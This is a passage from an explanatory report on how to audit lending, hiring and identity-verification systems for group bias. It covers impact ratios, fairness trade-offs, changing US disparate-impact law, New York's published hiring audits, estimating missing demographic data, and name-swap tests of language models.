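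Combining attributes soon produces very small groups. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 groups, some of which may have only a handful of applicants. Because the impact ratio uses the highest selection rate as its denominator, a tiny group can distort every other group's ratio. If a lender approves all three applicants in one group, that group's rate is 100%, and a group of 2,000 people with a 75% approval rate fails the four-fifths rule.

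Even when no group is very small, comparing many groups with the one that has the highest selection rate exaggerates the differences. If a tool gave everyone in 14 groups of 50 people a 50% chance of being selected, the highest group's rate would typically be near 62% and the lowest near 38% by chance, for an impact ratio of about 0.6.

Running many significance tests creates a similar problem, because each one can produce a false alarm. Thirteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 49% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^13). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the cut-off for *z* from 1.96 to about 2.9. That makes real differences harder to detect in small groups, which benefits an auditee that wants a clean result. It's better for the auditor to name a few main comparisons beforehand, test those at the 5% level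 and label the rest as exploratory.

An auditee can also choose which of the many possible comparisons to report. Gerchick and colleagues cite a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which someone tries several datasets or models and presents the one with the most favorable figures. To guard against this, the auditor can ask the lender for a list of every bias test it ran, including those it did not report.

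### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Two mathematical results showed that different software with the same accuracy could not have settled the dispute, because the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, differed between the two groups.

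Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved the result for scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let *p* be the share of a group that repays, *x* the average score of those who repay and *y* the average score of those who default. In a calibrated model the average score of the whole group equals *p*. The group consists of repayers and defaulters, so

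*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who repays scores 1 and everyone who defaults scores 0.

In the lender's trial, 80% of group A and 70% of group B repaid. If each approval counts as a score of 90% and each refusal as 40%, repayers average 85% in group A and about 79% in group B, while defaulters average 60% and 50%. Because the model is calibrated and a smaller share of group B repaid, repayers in group B have to score lower on average than those in group A.

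Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), gave the equivalent result for yes-or-no decisions. If *v* is the share of approved applicants who repay, then

false positive rate = true positive rate × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

For group A this gives a false positive rate of 0.90 × 4 × 1/9 = 40%, and for group B 0.77 × 2.33 × 1/9 = 20%, as in the table. If the lender raised group B's true positive rate to 90% while keeping *v* at 90% for both groups, group B's false positive rate would be 23%, still far from group A's 40%. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the groups must differ in at least one of *v*, the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

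A lender with a table like this one can pass on one measure and fail on another, so the auditor has to choose the criterion before seeing the results. The choice should depend on who is harmed by which error. For a lender, the serious harm is refusing someone who would have repaid, so the true positive rate is the natural main measure. For a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, the main measure would be the rate at which it flags honest claimants. Outside a trial, the lender cannot calculate a true positive rate, so its auditor would probably have to use the impact ratio and the repayment rates of approved borrowers instead, and should explain that limitation beside the result.

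Calibration alone is weak evidence. The lender could ignore all differences between applicants in group B and give each a score of 70%, the group's average repayment rate. The score would be perfectly calibrated, since 70% of them would repay, but with a cut-off at 75% the lender would refuse all 1,000. Base rates also need checking. If the lender charges group B higher interest, more of the group's borrowers will default, and the model will learn from a difference that the lender helped to create.

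### Moving the decision threshold

A model usually produces a score, and the deployer decides how high a score must be for approval. Suppose the lender's model gives four scores, 95%, 85%, 55% and 25%, and each score is accurate in both groups. In group A, 400 people score 95%, 400 score 85%, 100 score 55% and 100 score 25%. In group B, the numbers are 300, 300, 200 and 200. A cut-off at 85% reproduces the original table.

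| Lowest score approved | Approved, A and B | Impact ratio | Refused, A and B | Repayers refused, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 60% and 70% | 53% and 59% |
| 85% | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | 20% and 40% | 10% and 23% |
| 55% | 90% and 80% | 0.89 | 10% and 20% | 3% and 7% |

Lowering the cut-off from 85% to 55% would let the lender pass the four-fifths rule without changing the model. The lender would still refuse group B twice as often as group A. It would also make 300 more loans, of which 135 would default. Approved borrowers would no longer repay at the same rate in both groups (86% in A and 81% in B), although every score would remain calibrated.

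A fairness result therefore applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured, and the auditor should test the one that the lender uses. Gerchick and colleagues explain that, for tools that only score candidates, New York City's hiring rules instead have the audit report the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a much larger disparity than the one measured at the median.

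The lender could also equalise the approval rates at 80% by using a cut-off of 85% for group A and 55% for group B. But it would then approve an applicant in group B with a score of 55% and refuse one in group A with the same score because of their group. That is intentional discrimination if the groups are races or sexes, so a lender that wants a smaller disparity has to achieve it another way.

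### From a difference to unlawful discrimination

Equal treatment can also produce an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose the lender approves 90% of applications for secured loans and 50% for unsecured loans in both groups. If 750 people in group A apply for secured loans and 250 for unsecured loans, the lender approves 675 + 125 = 800. If 250 people in group B apply for secured loans and 750 for unsecured loans, it approves 225 + 375 = 600. The overall impact ratio is 600/800 = 0.75, although the ratio within each product is 1.

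This explains the difference but does not necessarily excuse it. If staff steered group B towards unsecured loans, separating the results by product would hide the discrimination. An auditor should adjust for a factor only with good reason to think that the lender did not influence it improperly. Differences that remain after adjustment are harder to explain away. The National Consumer Law Center's press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size.

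US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, sets out a three-step test for disparate impact. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

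An auditor compares the groups at each stage separately to establish that a particular practice caused a disparity. If the model recommends both groups at equal rates and the disparity appears only after human review, the model is not the cause. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a comparison between the mostly white and mostly non-white parts of a salmon cannery's workforce because it did not isolate any one hiring practice.

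The Uniform Guidelines describe three kinds of validation for showing that a test is job-related. An employer can show that test scores correlate with performance at work, that the test consists of tasks representative of the job, or that it measures a trait important for doing the job well. The nearest equivalent for the lender is repayment data showing that higher scores go with fewer defaults.

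The evidence about alternatives is in the development records. If the developer trained 30 versions of the model, the auditor would want the accuracy and impact ratio of each. If one version had the same accuracy as the lender's model and an impact ratio of 0.85, the lender's ratio of 0.75 would be hard to defend. If nobody looked for an alternative, the auditor can report that as a finding.

### Arguments over outcome ratios

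The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, has forcefully attacked the use of outcome ratios. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, often for reasons outside the employer's control, and that an unofficial quota may be the easiest protection against a lawsuit.

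The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that the city had itself discriminated by race, since it lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. The case shows that employers respond to ratios as the opinion describes.

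The argument for looking at outcomes begins with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because of the requirements' effects. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes in a footnote that the finding about intent was controversial. Duke Power's jobs had been rigidly segregated, and it introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. If a court could miss discriminatory intent on those facts, a law that required proof of intent would leave much discrimination unaddressed.

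Intent is even harder to find when software makes the selection. A model has no motives to investigate, and its developer may not know that one of its inputs stands in for race. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center lists AI résumé reviews, unnecessary degree requirements and limits on commuting distance among the practices that can exclude people for reasons unrelated to their ability to do the job.

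Under the three-step test, an employer with a low ratio must explain the practice, but the ratio alone does not settle the case. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that explaining is itself a heavy burden, and counts 34 items of "essential" documentation in the Uniform Guidelines for a single type of validation study. The complaint about the guidelines is fair, but the opinion's remedy goes much further. An employer would need to show only that its practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose, so a hiring model with even slight predictive power would presumably pass. The opinion also treats aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, although they closely resemble the requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.

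There is also a technical objection, separate from the constitutional one. Gerchick and colleagues cite scholars who consider ratios for a single tool misleading, because hiring usually involves several connected tools and human decisions. For example, a tool with a ratio of 0.95 may pass its results to a manager who rejects most of the women it recommends.

### What US agencies now enforce

In April 2025 an executive order set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and federal agencies have since abandoned most of their disparate-impact work.

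The most important change for lenders is a new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concludes that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. It reasons that the text does not refer to effects and that the Supreme Court has never decided the point. The earlier regulation recognised such claims, relying on reports by congressional committees. In one of these reports, a Senate committee said in 1976 that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide.

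The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its fair-lending handbook in 2025.

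Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Rouzer describes the second, which the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed on 29 October.

In employment, the EEOC has stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, citing the growing use of AI tools that may contain "inherent biases". OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations but still requires selection methods to be job-related.

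The EEOC is preparing to withdraw the guidelines that are the main official source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, and the withdrawal would not bind other agencies. An auditor who plans to use the guidelines as a criterion should check their status first.

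Housing regulation is moving the same way. In January, the federal housing department proposed a rule, *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (HUD, 2026). The rule would eliminate all of the department's disparate-impact regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The association also reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact provisions for organisations that receive federal money.

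None of this changes the statutes or overrules the Supreme Court, which has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment, age discrimination and housing. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick says that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers that the opinion is no "free pass" to stop monitoring their selection tools. The Office of Legal Counsel leaves age discrimination aside and accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intent. Even on the opinion's narrow reading, therefore, an employer that knew of a large disparity and refused an equally good alternative could be in legal difficulty.

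### State rules on testing

States enforce their own discrimination laws, and some have acted on disparate impact in lending. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 on how disparate impact works under its discrimination law, including in lending. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over allegations that included a failure to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. The models' inputs included the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

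California gives the most explicit weight to testing, though only in employment. Under its Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both a discrimination claim and the employer's defence. The regulations refer to the quality, recency and scope of the tests, the results, and the employer's response. A two-year-old test of an earlier model would carry little weight. If an employer found an impact ratio of 0.7 and changed nothing, the claimant may be able to use that as evidence.

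## The data behind a bias test, and New York's published hiring audits

To run a bias test, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to and what the system recommended for them. Auditors often lack some of this information, and outsiders rarely learn how much is missing. Under New York City's hiring law, however, employers must publish their results along with the number of people they could not assign to a group.

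### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. The city enacted it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

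According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice ten business days beforehand. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

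New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests at least for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, the categories employers already report to the EEOC. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group and for each combination of sex and race. Testing by age, disability or pregnancy is optional, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required groups.

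The auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, such a group could have 199 people, enough to reveal a large gap in selection rates. Audits often gave no ratio for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, or for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, enforces the local ones.

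Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same software, and the one that gives the score slightly less weight than the interview would not need an audit.

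### Finding the audits

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 and candidate notices from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, or they may have had no automated hiring tool, decided that their tool was outside the law, or posted the audit where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

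Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months on careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. The reports came from 31 organisations and 11 auditors. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all of that software falls under the law, so the difference between the two figures does not measure violations.

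The team also had to save copies of the reports as it found them. Some employers and auditors posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

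The published audits are probably more favourable than a random sample of employers' audits would be. An employer with a bad result can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, or keep the report private and risk a fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the claimant.

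### Made-up applicants and pooled employers

The law distinguishes historical data, which comes from real use of the tool, from test data, which is anything else. An auditor may use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how they obtained the test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They could not identify the type in the remaining 9%.

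Test data can be informative if the real tool scores realistic applications. In at least one audit, however, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. When scores are random, about half of every group scores above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither result is evidence about how the tool treats real candidates.

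Historical data has a different weakness, because auditors may pool it across employers. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, each with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Nine of them select 50% of each sex. The tenth sets a higher cut-off for a different kind of job and selects 50% of the men but 25% of the women. In the pooled data, the selection rate is 2,500/5,000 = 50% for men and 2,375/5,000 = 47.5% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.95. All ten employers could publish that figure, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

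Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a pooled dataset came from the employer that had posted the audit. Many of the numbers are identical in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue, a video-interview company, so the researchers suspect that the results come from the same analyses. Pooling could be a legitimate explanation, but the reports do not make the reason clear. The researchers also found that 62% of the audits did not include a job role and 86% did not include a date of first use, although the law requires the date.

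If the lender's developer supplied a bias report based on loans from ten banks, the auditor should ask for the lender's own applications as a separate set.

### What the published ratios show

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, which fails the four-fifths rule. One audit can contain two dozen ratios, and some will be low by chance, so this does not mean that half the tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each tool's results by sex, by race and by the combination as three separate sets, and 23% of those sets had a ratio below 0.8.

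The low ratios appeared only in the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, not in comparisons of men with women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern, as one would expect if small samples produced many of them.

Wright and colleagues' smaller collection contained 386 impact ratios from 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, an average of roughly one per report, so the results are less reassuring, and closer to the other study's, than the percentages suggest.

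Some of the reports also had inconsistent arithmetic. The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. In one audit, the auditor had apparently ignored groups smaller than 2% when choosing the comparison group, but still reported a ratio for one of them. In others, a selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the summary to include the number of applicants in each category, which helps readers find such errors.

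Some auditors and vendors drew conclusions that the data could not support. An audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Bounds for missing data

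Missing data is the most serious weakness in the New York audits. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants outnumbered those whose group was known. The law requires auditors to state how many people have missing data but allows them to leave those people out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each result. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *k*, and another *x* applicants did not state their group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected them all. The true rate therefore satisfies

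*k*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*k* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the top group's selection rate gives bounds on the impact ratio. If a group has 100 known applicants, 40 of them selected, and the top group's rate is 0.5, the reported ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. With another 50 applicants whose group is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 = 0.27 to 90/150 = 0.6, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At 1.2, the group would have the highest selection rate, and the former top group would have a ratio of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

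Across the New York audits, 70% of the lower bounds were below 0.8. That figure includes every ratio that was already below 0.8 before the adjustment, and it depends on an extreme assumption that cannot hold for all groups at once. Gerchick and colleagues therefore also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, and 28% of the lower bounds were then below 0.8. They preferred the extreme version because it required them to assume less, and because earlier research suggested that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who state it.

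An auditor with access to the tool's records can do better than either, because the auditor can see how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 and rejected 30, then at worst all 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and none of the selected ones do.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All could belong to the group, outcomes unknown | (40/150)/0.5 = 0.53 | (90/150)/0.5 = 1.20 |
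| 10 belong to the group, which has 20% of the known applicants, outcomes unknown | (40/110)/0.5 = 0.73 | (50/110)/0.5 = 0.91 |
| Any could belong to the group, and the tool selected 20 of the 50 | (40/130)/0.5 = 0.62 | (60/120)/0.5 = 1.00 |

All these bounds keep the top group's rate fixed at 0.5. If the top group is small, a few applicants whose group is unknown could change its rate too, which would widen the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish such bounds and the selection rate for people who did not disclose their group, both of which would take an auditor very little work.

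### Asking people and using official statistics

The most direct way to get the missing data is to ask applicants. What they report about their own race, sex or disability is more accurate than any database, but many applicants decline to answer, and some fear that the answer will count against them.

The timing of the question also matters. Suppose an employer sends its questionnaire after announcing its decisions, and everyone it selected replies but only half of those it rejected do. If it selected 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, the true impact ratio is 0.8. Among those who replied, the selection rates are 50/75 = 67% and 40/70 = 57%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. The employer looks fairer than it was, even though selected and rejected candidates replied at the same rates in both groups. It is better to ask before the decision and keep the answers inaccessible to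 both the model and the reviewers.

Lenders in the United States have an additional difficulty because credit rules generally forbid them to ask applicants about race. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, since federal law requires them to ask. Other lenders may ask under certain conditions to test their own compliance.

Official statistics can provide a rough comparison. If a group makes up 30% of adults in the lender's area but 10% of its approved borrowers, the lender should find out why. The group may have applied less often, perhaps because the lender advertised elsewhere. Population figures cannot provide a selection rate, because the census does not record who applied. Some countries do not have these figures. The French census, for example, does not ask about race or ethnicity.

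### Inferring race from name and address

When nobody has asked, an auditor can estimate race statistically. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on neighbourhoods. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it to study differences in health care, and the CFPB later used it to investigate car lenders. For someone with surname *s* living in area *g*, the formula is

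P(group | *s*, *g*) = P(group | *s*) × P(*g* | group) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that area. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a white person is three times as likely as a Black person to live in the applicant's area. Taking the area into account lowers the probability that the applicant is Black from 60% to (0.6 × 1)/(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3), or about 33%.

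The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true. It works fairly well for Hispanic and Asian Americans, many of whom have distinctive surnames. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so for them the estimate relies mostly on the address, and it is likely to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas as white. BISG is also weak for Native Americans and people of more than one race, and it can be wrong about people who changed their surname at marriage. The census figures cover everyone who lives in an area, but the people who apply for loans there may have a different racial and ethnic mix.

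Even accurate probabilities can produce the wrong impact ratio. Suppose surnames carry no information and a lender has 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. In North, 80 belong to group B and 20 to group A, and in South the numbers are reversed. The lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B in both places, so the true ratio is 0.75. In total, it approves 64 applicants in North and 76 in South.

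An auditor who knows only the addresses can weight each applicant by the probability of belonging to group B, which is 80% in North and 20% in South. The estimated approval rate is 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 76% = 66.4% for group B and, by the same method, 73.6% for group A. The estimated ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the actual ratio clearly fails it. The weighting mixes the two groups' results because it counts every applicant partly towards each group.

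The auditor could instead put each person in their most likely group, counting everyone in North as group B and everyone in South as group A. This does not reliably help. If the lender's decisions depended on neighbourhood alone, with 60% approved in North and 80% in South, this method would exaggerate the disparity.

| How the lender decides | True ratio | Weighted by probability | Most likely group |
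|---|---|---|---|
| By group: 80% of A and 60% of B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| By neighbourhood: 60% in North and 80% in South | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

BISG can overstate or understate a disparity, so its results are better for deciding where to investigate than for deciding whether a lender passes a threshold. An auditor who has self-reported data for some applicants should first run BISG on those applicants, compare the resulting ratios with the ones from the self-reported data, and publish the difference beside the main result.

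### The privacy objection

Collecting data on people's race, religion or disability creates a file that someone could steal or misuse. During the Second World War, for example, Dutch population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. Inferring these traits avoids the need for a questionnaire, but people may still object, and someone who declined to state their race may resent software that guesses it.

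The argument for collecting demographic data is that organisations "cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see", a point Gerchick and colleagues quote from earlier research. A lender that holds no data on ethnicity can still discriminate through addresses or shopping habits, and the people it refuses will find that very hard to prove. For decisions as important as credit and jobs, this argument seems the stronger one, provided that the organisation keeps the data apart from the decision process and uses it only to test for bias.

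EU law takes roughly that position. Data protection rules restrict the use of ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally applied only if the organisation could not do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The organisation also had to limit access and reuse, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. Guessing ethnicity from names does not avoid the restrictions, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic is also sensitive.

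One of the original conditions forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could be a problem for an outside auditor. The safest arrangement is probably for the auditor to write the test, watch the lender run it on its own computers, and take away only the totals. People can also decline to answer, so the auditor will still need bounds for missing data.

### Too few faces in Ontario

A bias test can also fail because it leaves out some of the people the system will be used on. Ontario bought a face recognition system, the Document Verification Service, to check the identity of people registering for online government services. Users take a live video of themselves and smile or move their heads to show that they are real. If the software rejects some groups more often, people in those groups will wait longer for services that may eventually include social assistance.

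Ontario's AI directive requires systems to be trained and tested on representative data. The province's Auditor General examined two test reports from the vendor. The 2022 report covered 214 people, a group the vendor described in the report as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The 2023 report tested whether the software could detect fake faces, and covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

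The arithmetic supports the vendor's warning. A group that made up 5% of the 214 subjects would have included about 11 people. Even if the software had recognised all 11, its true rejection rate for that group could be as high as 24% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The vendor had disclosed the weakness, but the ministry did not challenge the reports. At the time of the audit it had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch. It has since agreed to validate vendors' results using a sufficient sample of Ontario's population. An auditor can easily check for this kind of failure by listing every limitation in a vendor's report and asking what the buyer did about each one.

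### Enforcement in New York

DCWP has relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. Candidates can report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But a candidate who sees no notice usually cannot tell whether the employer used a tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

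The comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. So the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures for handling complaints, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

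The agency has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Even so, as of early December 2026 no penalty under Local Law 144 was widely known, although the agency could have sent warnings or settled cases without publicity.

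## Testing language models by changing only the person's identity

An auditor who can run an AI system can test it for bias without asking applicants their race or sex, because the auditor chooses which group each application represents. In a paired test, the auditor gives the system two applications that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a stated attribute such as a disability, and compares the results. If one version consistently does better, the changed detail must be the reason.

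Researchers have tested people this way for at least fifty years. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

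Auditors can run the same test on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some employers now use these models to screen résumés. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made test of hiring, lending and medical triage that costs less than $10 per model.

### Choosing names and preparing the applications

The auditor first needs names that clearly signal a group. For the 2024 working paper *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started from 100,000 names in North Carolina's voter file and kept the 20 that most strongly signalled each combination of race and sex. They then asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

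This check matters because the test can't detect bias if the name means nothing to the model. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, a 2026 résumé audit of human employers, points out that a weak signal pushes the measured gap towards zero. When Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran the check in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, four models almost always identified the applicant's group in the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applications. They did so in only 48% of the Native American applications and 8% of the White ones, and in most of the others they answered that they could not tell. If a test using those applications found no bias against Native Americans, it would be weak evidence that the models had none.

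Names also suggest social class, and Morla and colleagues accept that no test based on names can fully separate class from race. Using many names for each group at least shows whether a few unusual ones produced the result. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) ranks 76 first names from a large field experiment on employers. Callbacks did not differ significantly between names associated with the same race and sex, although other research had found that such names vary widely in the class they suggest. Employers were therefore probably responding to race and sex, but language models may behave differently.

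Next, the auditor prepares the applications. Real applications make the test more realistic but can contain other clues to the applicant's identity. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They changed names, titles and pronouns and removed mentions of a husband or wife. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse universities, because an applicant given a man's name might otherwise have had a degree from a women's college.

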